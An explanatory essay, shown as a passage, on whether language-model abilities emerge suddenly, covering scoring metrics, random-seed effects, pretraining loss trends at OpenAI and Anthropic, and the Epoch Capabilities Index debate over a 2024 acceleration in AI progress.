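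On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. The researchers suggest that the four are simply harder, since scores on reading comprehension questions in much the same format as MMLU had no flat stretch.

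They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The turning point remained with both metrics, which began to show real improvement at about the same loss as accuracy did.

The Brier score did improve before that point, but Du and colleagues explain why this isn't evidence of learning the subject. On a question with four options, the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. A model that gives each option 25% on every question scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that puts 100% on a random option scores 2 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and it is wrong three times in four, so it averages 1.5. It can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probability evenly over the options, without learning anything about the subject. Before the turning point, the models in the experiment did no better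 than 0.75.

The same objection might apply to the LaMDA result, if LaMDA's early gains also came from better calibration without knowing more of the answers. It doesn't affect the arithmetic results, where the answers contained more and more correct digits. The two papers also plotted models differently, one by size and the other by loss. Du and colleagues have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether a continuous metric always removes a flat stretch, because they used closely spaced checkpoints (saved copies of a model during training) and a clear baseline for guessing.

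However, scores rose gradually after the turning point rather than jumping. An evaluator who tested often would therefore have some warning before scores became high, but none before they first began to improve. The evaluator could use pretraining loss to predict that first improvement if the turning point were known in advance. But the turning point of 2.2 holds only for one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, and nobody can find the turning point for a new ability until some model has passed it.

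### Training runs that differ only by chance

Charts of ability against size usually show one model at each size. Training involves chance, because a random seed sets the model's starting values and the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to see how much the seed matters. In one experiment, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some runs succeeding and others failing almost completely.

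As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Suppose the share is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes. Someone who trains one model at each size might see the two smallest fail and the three largest succeed, and report a threshold at the third size. With other seeds, the threshold could appear at a different size. The average over many runs would rise steadily, even though each model either had the ability or lacked it.

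All-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the groups, because the results still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. They found the same on MMLU with Qwen2.5, a real language model with half a billion parameters. They randomly reset its final layers 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored near 0% and another scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The loss on the exam also split into groups, while the loss on the training text had a smooth distribution with one peak. The split mostly reflects whether a copy had learned to answer in the required format, so it provides little evidence about sudden gains in knowledge.

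Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the models for the cause of sudden gains. They used Pythia models, which are open and have saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints, usually less than 1% of training apart. This probability is continuous and covers only one token, so neither a scoring threshold nor the length of the answer can explain the jump. Larger models jumped earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes the jump occurred with all ten seeds.

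The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. In the repetition task, some parts of the model learned to attend to the previous token and others to locate what to copy. When the researchers transplanted the later attention patterns into the checkpoint before the jump, they recovered most of the missing performance. This is the best evidence so far that some jumps reflect real changes in a model, though the tasks were simple and the models tiny by current standards.

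It also suggests how a model's average loss can fall smoothly even if it gains individual abilities suddenly. In a further experiment, a small network had to learn which earlier digits determined each later one. It learned the rules one at a time, each with an abrupt fall in loss, in an order that varied with the random seed. If a large model learns thousands of such patterns at different moments, these abrupt falls could average out into a smooth curve, and an evaluator who tracks only the average would miss them.

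*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) provides weaker evidence. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to produce Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but the output seemed to reorganise around passes 230 to 250 through the data. The number of different misspelt words peaked and then fell sharply, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5.

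Hong and Hong count a word as correct only if it appears in the training text, so every letter must be right. This is exact match applied to single words, and it could turn a steady improvement in spelling into a steep rise in the score, even though they present their statistics as continuous measures that avoid artificial thresholds. Rescoring the same output by the share of correct letters would have been a useful check.

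### Why a multiple-choice score is hard to forecast

Metrics that change gradually can still be hard to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a multiple-choice score is calculated, using five model families and twelve well-known benchmarks. The model first gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next. The evaluator then rescales the probabilities of only the listed options so that they add up to 100%. Finally, the option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice.

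At each step, the researchers measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute. In their main example, a school science test, the correlation for the initial probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. After they rescaled the probabilities of the answer options, it was above 0.75 on only 40% of questions, and converting the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

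The loss of predictability comes from the probabilities of the wrong options. If a model assigns 40% to the correct option on a four-option question, it will answer correctly when the other three have 20% each, but wrongly when one of them has the remaining 60%. The next table shows an invented question across four models of increasing size. Any probability not shown goes to other words.

| Model | Correct option | Rival option that gains slowly | Answer | Rival option that gains quickly | Answer |
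|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | wrong | 2% | wrong |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | wrong | 5% | wrong |
| 3 | 8% | 6% | right | 12% | wrong |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | right | 25% | wrong |

The correct option gains equally in both cases, so a perfect forecast of its probability wouldn't predict the model's answer. In real data, the probabilities of wrong options usually rise along with the probability of the right one, but by amounts that vary greatly between questions. Wei and colleagues had noticed something similar in LaMDA. The probabilities of correct and incorrect options rose together at first, and accuracy improved when they began to separate. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because shifts in probability between wrong options don't cancel out.

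The Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that switching to it did not restore predictability. Because the Brier score is continuous, this result qualifies the 2023 paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. The most predictable quantity was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which does not depend on the wrong options. The researchers suggested forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately for every question, but did not show that such forecasts would be accurate.

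Work in 2025 and 2026 has clarified the forecasting problem more than it has improved the forecasts. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a training run succeeds and the score of a successful run. This is more realistic than predicting a single trend line, but estimating the chance takes many runs, which nobody can afford at the largest sizes. They also cite an earlier finding by Snell and colleagues that extra training on a task can make an emergent ability appear in smaller models. To anticipate what future models might do, a developer can train a current model on a worrying task and check whether its flat scores start to rise.

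The attention experiments offer another possible warning sign, because an evaluator could watch for the internal patterns that an ability needs. So far, Baherwani and colleagues have identified those patterns by comparing a model that has the ability with an earlier one that lacks it, which explains a jump only after it has happened. The models in all these experiments also mostly answered immediately, whereas today's reasoning models write at length first, so the probability of one option at the start is a much weaker guide to their final answer.

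### Four meanings of "emergent"

Part of the disagreement is about how to define an emergent ability. Wei and colleagues required only that it be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed a stricter claim, that abilities appear both sharply and unpredictably. Du and colleagues used pretraining loss instead of size, calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. An ability can meet this last definition and still improve gradually after it appears, as performance on MMLU did.

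The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that disputes over metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. In his view, an ability is emergent when it belongs to the network as a whole and comes from the interaction of many simple parts, none of which has it. Recognising a cat would qualify, since no single artificial neuron recognises cats. On this definition, a smooth performance curve is no evidence against emergence.

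Havlík's definition doesn't help anyone choose a metric, though he may be right about the concept. Evaluators need to know whether they will have warning before an ability appears, and his definition doesn't settle this because a property of the whole network can grow slowly or quickly. The sharp-and-unpredictable definition is the most useful for safety, provided the evaluator treats sharpness and unpredictability separately.

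### What a second scoring rule can settle

If a jump in scores disappears when the same answers are scored by edit distance, and the test is large enough, then exact-match scoring produced the jump. That doesn't show that edit distance measures anything people need. If a customer owes £12,345, bills for £12,346 and £92,345 are both one digit off, but the first is wrong by £1 and the second by £80,000. A model that goes from four wrong digits to two halves its edit distance, but its bills are still useless. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they knew of no research on whether human judgement has thresholds.

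Probability has the same weakness, because a model can become ten times as likely to give the right answer while a wrong answer remains more likely. An evaluator who wants to forecast useful work therefore needs a strict score that measures success, a smoother score that improves earlier, and evidence that the smoother score predicts the strict one. This is fairly easy in arithmetic, where each sum has one correct answer and errors are easy to count. It is harder in programming, because two correct repairs to the same program may share almost no tokens, and a single wrong token can stop the program from running. Distance from a reference solution is therefore a poor measure of how close an attempt came to working.

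## Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Pretraining loss gives partial credit without anyone having to judge how close a wrong answer came to working. The evaluator takes a text that the model didn't see in training, such as a program, and records the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A model that can't write the whole program can still get better at predicting its tokens.

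*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to combine these probabilities into one number. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. The average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. The table shows this calculation for two models on an invented line of four tokens.

| Token | Probability from model A | Loss | Probability from model B | Loss |
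|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.11 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.61 | 30% | 1.20 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.22 | 85% | 0.16 |
| Average | | 0.66 | | 0.48 |

Perplexity is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which gives 1.9 for model A and 1.6 for model B. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The same probabilities determine how far the model could compress the text. An ideal code spends one bit on a token whose probability is one half and two bits on one whose probability is one quarter. Dividing the loss by 0.69 therefore gives the average number of bits needed per token, about 0.95 for model A and 0.70 for model B. This is why Pachocki treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

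Loss falls gradually partly because it depends on the logarithm of the correct token's probability, which can rise substantially long before the model gets the token right. Raising that probability from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on the token by 0.69, as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. At 2%, the model would still almost always write something else, so exact match would hardly change. Averaging over thousands of tokens smooths out any remaining sudden changes.

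Averaging can also hide a sudden gain in ability. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a thousand, and the probability a model gives those tokens suddenly rises from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by only 0.0045. Until early 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by that much about every two and a half months, so nobody watching the average would notice anything unusual. The average also weights every token equally, so a closing bracket that any model can predict counts as much as the one symbol that determines whether a program works.

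Loss on real text can't reach zero, because writers and programmers make choices that no reader could foresee. Nobody knows exactly how low it can go.

### What scaling laws predict

Loss became a standard research measure because it followed simple curves. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI found that loss fell as a power of the compute used in training. The exponent was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute cut the loss by about 11%. The absolute drop shrinks slightly with each tenfold increase, so a model with a loss of 3.00 would go to 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times.

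Developers could use these curves to make forecasts. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own codebase by extending a curve fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Kaplan still recommends loss as a research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer makes a model bigger and changes as little else as possible. Between releases, developers also change the training text, network design and training procedure. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured the effect of such changes by training small models on every combination of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Training the largest of these models took about 10^19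 operations, far fewer than a commercial model requires, so the split may differ at the frontier.

Patel and Han had to compare their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss, because a fixed test text would have favoured models trained on similar text. The same problem affects any company that tracks its own models' loss on a fixed text, because its training text changes from year to year.

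### OpenAI's record and METR's two lines

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. It measured all of them on the same text from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. The table gives some of the values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each value into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming the values are plain averages per token.

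| Model or milestone | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% |

Pretraining loss hardly moved for most of the period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although almost three years separate them. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is large.

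For METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham summarised the record with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, choosing the breakpoint and both slopes to fit the data as closely as possible. They left out an unreleased internal model. The breakpoint fell in February 2026. The loss dropped by about 0.022 a year before it and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. METR fitted two joined lines, which have four adjustable numbers (a starting level, two slopes and a date), to at most 13 points, few of them after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The earlier line also averages two different periods. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and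 GPT-4, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the line's average rate, and then stayed nearly level. A fit that started with GPT-4 would probably make the later acceleration look larger.

Even with that uncertainty, the bend matters for forecasts. At the new rate, a developer with a model at 0.76 would expect to reach 0.70 to 0.68 in about five or six months, compared with 2.7 to 3.6 years at the old rate. A scaling law wouldn't have predicted the change, because if compute grows by the same factor every year and nothing else changes, the yearly fall in loss should shrink.

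### What could have bent the curve

One explanation, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, is that OpenAI was catching up after it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. The breakpoint coincides with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then the company also had far more computing power than its last successful large run had used, and could apply it in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. That is enough time for another of the largest training runs, which outsiders estimate take three to four months.

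gw offers this as the default explanation that others should have to beat, not as an established fact, and criticises METR for leaving it out. If it is right, the steep line mixes a lasting improvement with a one-off recovery, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI systems have started to speed up pretraining research, the fall could continue or steepen. A few months of data can't distinguish the two.

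Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested its models only on code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on it. Doubling the share of code in the training text usually lowers the loss on code, even if the model improves at nothing else. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text.

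Models that anyone can download provide some evidence against Ord's concern. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) measured the loss of such models on three mixtures of text, one of web pages, one of code and one of miscellaneous material. Each mixture combined three datasets, and all the text was newer than anything the models had trained on. Models that did well on one mixture generally did well on the others. But agreement between single datasets was sometimes weaker, and OpenAI's record is based on a single source of text. The open models also come from other companies, which may not have shifted towards code in the same way or at the same time.

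Changing the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k with GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large and can cover the same text with fewer tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a file add up to 910 over 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.91. If a new tokenizer splits the file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the whole file as well as before, the average rises to 0.96. This apparent setback equals about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

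If OpenAI didn't correct for the change in tokenizer, its models may have improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-4o than the record shows, and the bend in 2026 would look sharper than it was. The change came too early to have caused the steep fall itself. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem, and Ivanov made a similar correction for the open models.

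More measurements would help separate these explanations. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from OpenAI's larger training runs. Measuring loss on essays, scientific papers or other companies' code would test Ord's concern directly.

Records from other developers would help too, and Anthropic published its own in December 2026. Kaplan's curve also falls over time. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have dropped faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. OpenAI's pattern fits gw's account of a company recovering from a setback, but the setback can't explain any speedup at Anthropic, whose loss shows no such pause.

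Each company used its own code as the test text, so the two sets of values can't be compared directly. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's post, says only the slopes can be compared. Comparing slopes can also mislead, because a fall of 0.05 may be easier to achieve on one codebase than on another.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's post compares the loss of several models with their scores on a capability index. The OpenAI models show how far the two can diverge. The table uses values from oaoage.

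| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 predicts text noticeably better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by loss would put the weaker model first. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI estimated that five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the ten points between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet would equal two doublings, and the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would equal more than four.

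Developers measure pretraining loss before post-training begins, so two products built from the same pretrained model have the same loss, whatever the developer does to them afterwards. The loss covers only the first of the three parts of the work that Raschka describes. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

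The gap is especially wide for reasoning models. Loss doesn't measure their skill at working through a problem step by step, because they have to predict each token of someone else's text immediately. According to overfeed.news's summary of OpenAI's post, reasoning at length doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Measuring loss after reinforcement learning wouldn't help much, since that training rewards success at tasks and may make the model worse at imitating ordinary text.

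OpenAI's pretraining loss and Epoch AI's index began improving faster at different times. Epoch AI dates the acceleration of its index to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was almost flat then. When the loss began to fall steeply in early 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a break in its trend. Epoch AI tracks the best model from any company, so part of the mismatch could come from comparing the whole industry with one developer.

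The mismatch is still surprisingly large. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, with a loss 0.028 lower. If that ratio held generally, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add more than 50 points a year through pretraining alone, while Epoch AI's trend for the best models is 16.6 points a year. The comparison is rough because it rests on two models that may also differ in post-training, but it makes a fixed ratio between loss and ability hard to believe.

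Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed a possible explanation in December 2026, which Techkoll describes. Their hypothesis is that models differ in how well they predict and in how much they gain from writing more tokens, and that the mix of these abilities in OpenAI's models has changed over time. The indexes reward both abilities because they let models write at length, whereas loss reflects only prediction. The hypothesis easily accounts for the fast progress in 2024 and 2025 at nearly constant loss. To explain the absence of a break in 2026, it also seems to require that gains from longer reasoning slowed as pretraining sped up. That would be a coincidence unless OpenAI shifted its effort from longer reasoning to pretraining, or the newest models haven't yet learned to make full use of their better predictions.

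Ivanov estimated how much progress occurs without improvements in pretraining loss by fitting a formula to 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's index score from its release date and its loss, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so about half of that pace (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%) would have continued without any improvement in loss.

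The release date in this formula stands for everything that improved over time apart from loss, including post-training and the amount of reasoning a model does. Ivanov included only reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the large gain from introducing reasoning, which accounts for much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Ivanov is also unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The result is still evidence against dismissing loss altogether, because among models of the same general type, lower loss went with higher scores even after controlling for release date.

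### Which abilities arrive at which loss

Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress in compression. The mathematics results at about 0.76 support this view, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance people notice in practice. The step from GPT-4o to o3 is the best evidence against Pachocki's view.

Pachocki's own forecast shows the limits of the metric. Pachocki expects models between 0.70 and 0.68 to bring further transformative abilities, but adds, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says that developers may not be testing for them today. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's axis.

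Even in hindsight, a loss value such as 0.76 reflects both the pretrained model and its post-training. With 2023's post-training methods, the same pretrained model might have produced no important mathematics, and better methods might have got the same results at a higher loss. The 0.76 figure can't be applied to another company's models, and neither can the turning point of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found for exam questions.

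When a model is used to compress text for storage, a fall of 0.1 in loss saves about 0.14 bits per token wherever on the scale it happens. But the same fall might bring a major new ability or a modest improvement across many old ones. A developer can extend the steeper line to estimate when a model will reach a loss of 0.70, but has to post-train that model and test it on real tasks to learn what it can do.

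## Scores that combine many benchmarks

No single benchmark covers the full range of models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-2 and the much weaker GPT-1 would both score zero. On WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading, OpenAI's o1 and the stronger o3 would both get nearly everything right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

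In a capability index, a new test can replace one that has saturated if the scores from both are on a common scale.

### One curve for every test

The Epoch Capabilities Index adapts item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. Instead of counting right answers, the method estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together, from the pattern of who got what right. Epoch AI treats AI models as the candidates and whole benchmarks as the questions. Its formula is

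score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its steepness. The symbol σ stands for the S-shaped logistic curve, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Inverting the formula converts scores into distances. On a benchmark with α = 1, a score of 88% puts a model about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a score of 27% puts it about 1 unit below, so two models with these scores are about 3 units apart. With α = 2, which is steeper, the same scores would mean a gap of only 1.5 units. A benchmark is steep when its tasks are all about equally hard. If an index uses the wrong steepness for a benchmark, the distances it calculates from that benchmark's scores will also be wrong.

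Distances are least reliable near 0% and 100%. With α = 1, going from 98% to 99% counts as 0.7 units, as much as going from 50% to 67%, even though on a test of 100 questions it takes only one more correct answer instead of 17. Errors in the answer key distort distances most near 100%, because if 5% of the listed answers are wrong, even a perfect model may never score above 95%.

### Joining tests that overlap

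Two models that have taken different tests can be compared if a third model has taken both. In the table, model A has taken only an easy test, model C only a hard one, and model B both. Both tests have α = 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set to zero.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | not taken (formula predicts 0.7%) | −1 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | not taken (formula predicts 99.3%) | 73% | 5 |

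B is 2 units above the easy test and 2 units below the hard one, so the hard test has a difficulty of 4. C scores 73% on the hard test, which puts C at 5, or 6 units above A. Neither test alone could measure that gap, because A would score almost zero on the hard test and C almost 100% on the easy one.

The estimates for the hard test and for C depend on B's two scores. If B scored 12% on the hard test only because the evaluator gave it poor software, and would otherwise have scored 27%, then the correct values are 3 for the hard test's difficulty and 4 for C's capability. When many models link the tests, such errors partly cancel out.

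Epoch AI's 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. It left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models provide few links between benchmarks. A standard fitting program then adjusted each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The program used no release dates or training compute figures, so the method did not assume the roughly linear rise in capability over time that the paper found.

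Epoch AI ran some benchmarks itself under consistent conditions but took most results from outside sources, which often test different models with different software. It also thinks the newest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them yet. Since each benchmark counts as one question, splitting a benchmark in half would double its influence without adding information. Using question-by-question results would avoid this, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

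The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, and this works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula's predictions explain 81% of the variation in scores on average. The exceptions follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognising places from images. Google's Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate Epoch AI analysis described this pattern as a second dimension, "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Two models with equal index scores can therefore perform quite differently on a particular task, including a dangerous one.

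### Where the points come from

Benchmark scores alone can't determine the units or zero point of the capability scale. The predicted scores stay the same if you double every capability and difficulty while halving every steepness, or if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI fixed the scale in its paper by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

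The published index rescales the paper's scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. One unit on the paper's scale equals about 24 index points. The two anchor models set the size of a point, but they don't make the points evenly spaced.

Scores for older models are much less certain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, around a central estimate of 119. Its interval for GPT-4 runs from 115 to 133, compared with 147 to 153 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4's interval spans more points than the best models now gain in a year.

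Uncertainty about early models' scores affects any claim that progress has sped up. At the central estimates, the index rose 11 points in the 27 months from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 5 points a year. It then rose 20 points in less than 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, or about 18 a year. By this crude comparison, the pace more than tripled. If GPT-3.5's true score was at the bottom of its range, the earlier rise was 26 points, or more than 11 a year, and the same comparison shows the pace rising by about half.

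### The bend of April 2024

Before looking for an acceleration in real data, Epoch AI tested whether its method could detect one. It simulated scores from a world in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, calculated the index, and fitted two joined lines to the best models' index scores. With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected the change two to three months after it began. On simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Epoch AI recommends treating a detection as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

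On the real data, the fitted lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 units a year afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the doubling that the researchers required for a detection. A later update of the index estimates the acceleration at 90%, and also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, dated to October 2024. The first reasoning model in the index, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the lines met, but a fit to a few dozen models can easily miss the true date by that much.

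In April 2026, Epoch AI compared four metrics using a more demanding method and found a speedup in the index, the logarithm of the time horizon and a combined mathematics score, but not in WeirdML V2. It tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earliest results, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated. A curve that merely follows fluctuations in past results predicts poorly in this test.

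Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described the three metrics that sped up. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. The result also held when Epoch AI filled in the days between releases, which prevents a burst of frequent launches from looking like faster progress. But several upward-bending curves predicted almost as well, so the data support an acceleration but don't show its shape.

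### Did the models speed up, or did the tests change?

Lewis offers another explanation for the bend. Around 2024, many new benchmarks appeared that focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which are what reasoning models do best. An index that combines these benchmarks with older ones may gradually change what it measures.

Suppose that models' knowledge improves steadily by 1 unit a year and their reasoning by 2. If the available tests depend 80% on knowledge and 20% on reasoning, the pooled score rises by 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 units a year. If evaluators then switch to tests with the opposite mix, it rises by 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.8 units a year. The score now rises 50% faster, although neither ability is improving faster than before.

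Lewis argues that such a shift would also make the new benchmarks look steeper, because they would separate reasoning models more sharply than older tests did. This fits the data in the index, where benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty for extreme values.

The formula estimates α separately for each test to correct for steepness, but this works only if scores on every test follow the same S-shape, apart from being shifted and stretched. Lewis doubts that they do, and notes that if each test can have its own shape, the data determine only the order of the models. The penalty may also matter. If the new tests are twice as steep as the old ones but the index treats them as only 1.5 times as steep, it will exaggerate gaps measured on the new tests by a third. That alone would be enough to turn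 an acceleration of about 1.5 into one of 1.95.

The trend in time horizons also bends upward, but Lewis thinks it may have the same flaw. METR's task set combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and success rates climb more steeply on tasks with many steps. Progress on the combined set speeds up once models have solved about a quarter of the tasks, roughly where the long ones begin.

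Epoch AI's best evidence that the acceleration isn't purely an artefact is its mathematics score, which also accelerates even though it covers a single subject and uses results on individual questions instead of whole-test averages. Lewis replies that only one of its component tests, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, and that this test is 30% to 40% less steep than the later ones. The mathematics line also seems to bend less than the full index, which fits Lewis's account. The lack of a bend in WeirdML V2, a single test whose steepness doesn't change over time, fits it too, although Epoch AI has other explanations.

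Results on fixed older tests suggest that at least part of the acceleration was real. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles date from 2019, so a change of test can't explain the breakthrough on them that came with extended reasoning. But ARC-AGI-1 tests reasoning, so it can't show that progress also accelerated in other areas.

The evidence suggests that progress in mathematics, programming and puzzles did accelerate after 2024, but it doesn't show that AI capability in general began to grow 90% faster. This is hard to check by refitting the index using only tests from before 2024, because the best models have since saturated most of them. Evaluators could prevent the same dispute in future by setting aside a wide range of difficult tests now and keeping the mix fixed.

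### Anthropic's version and a second acceleration

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, from internal as well as public tests, so its scores don't match Epoch AI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on AECI to judge whether AI is speeding up the company's research.

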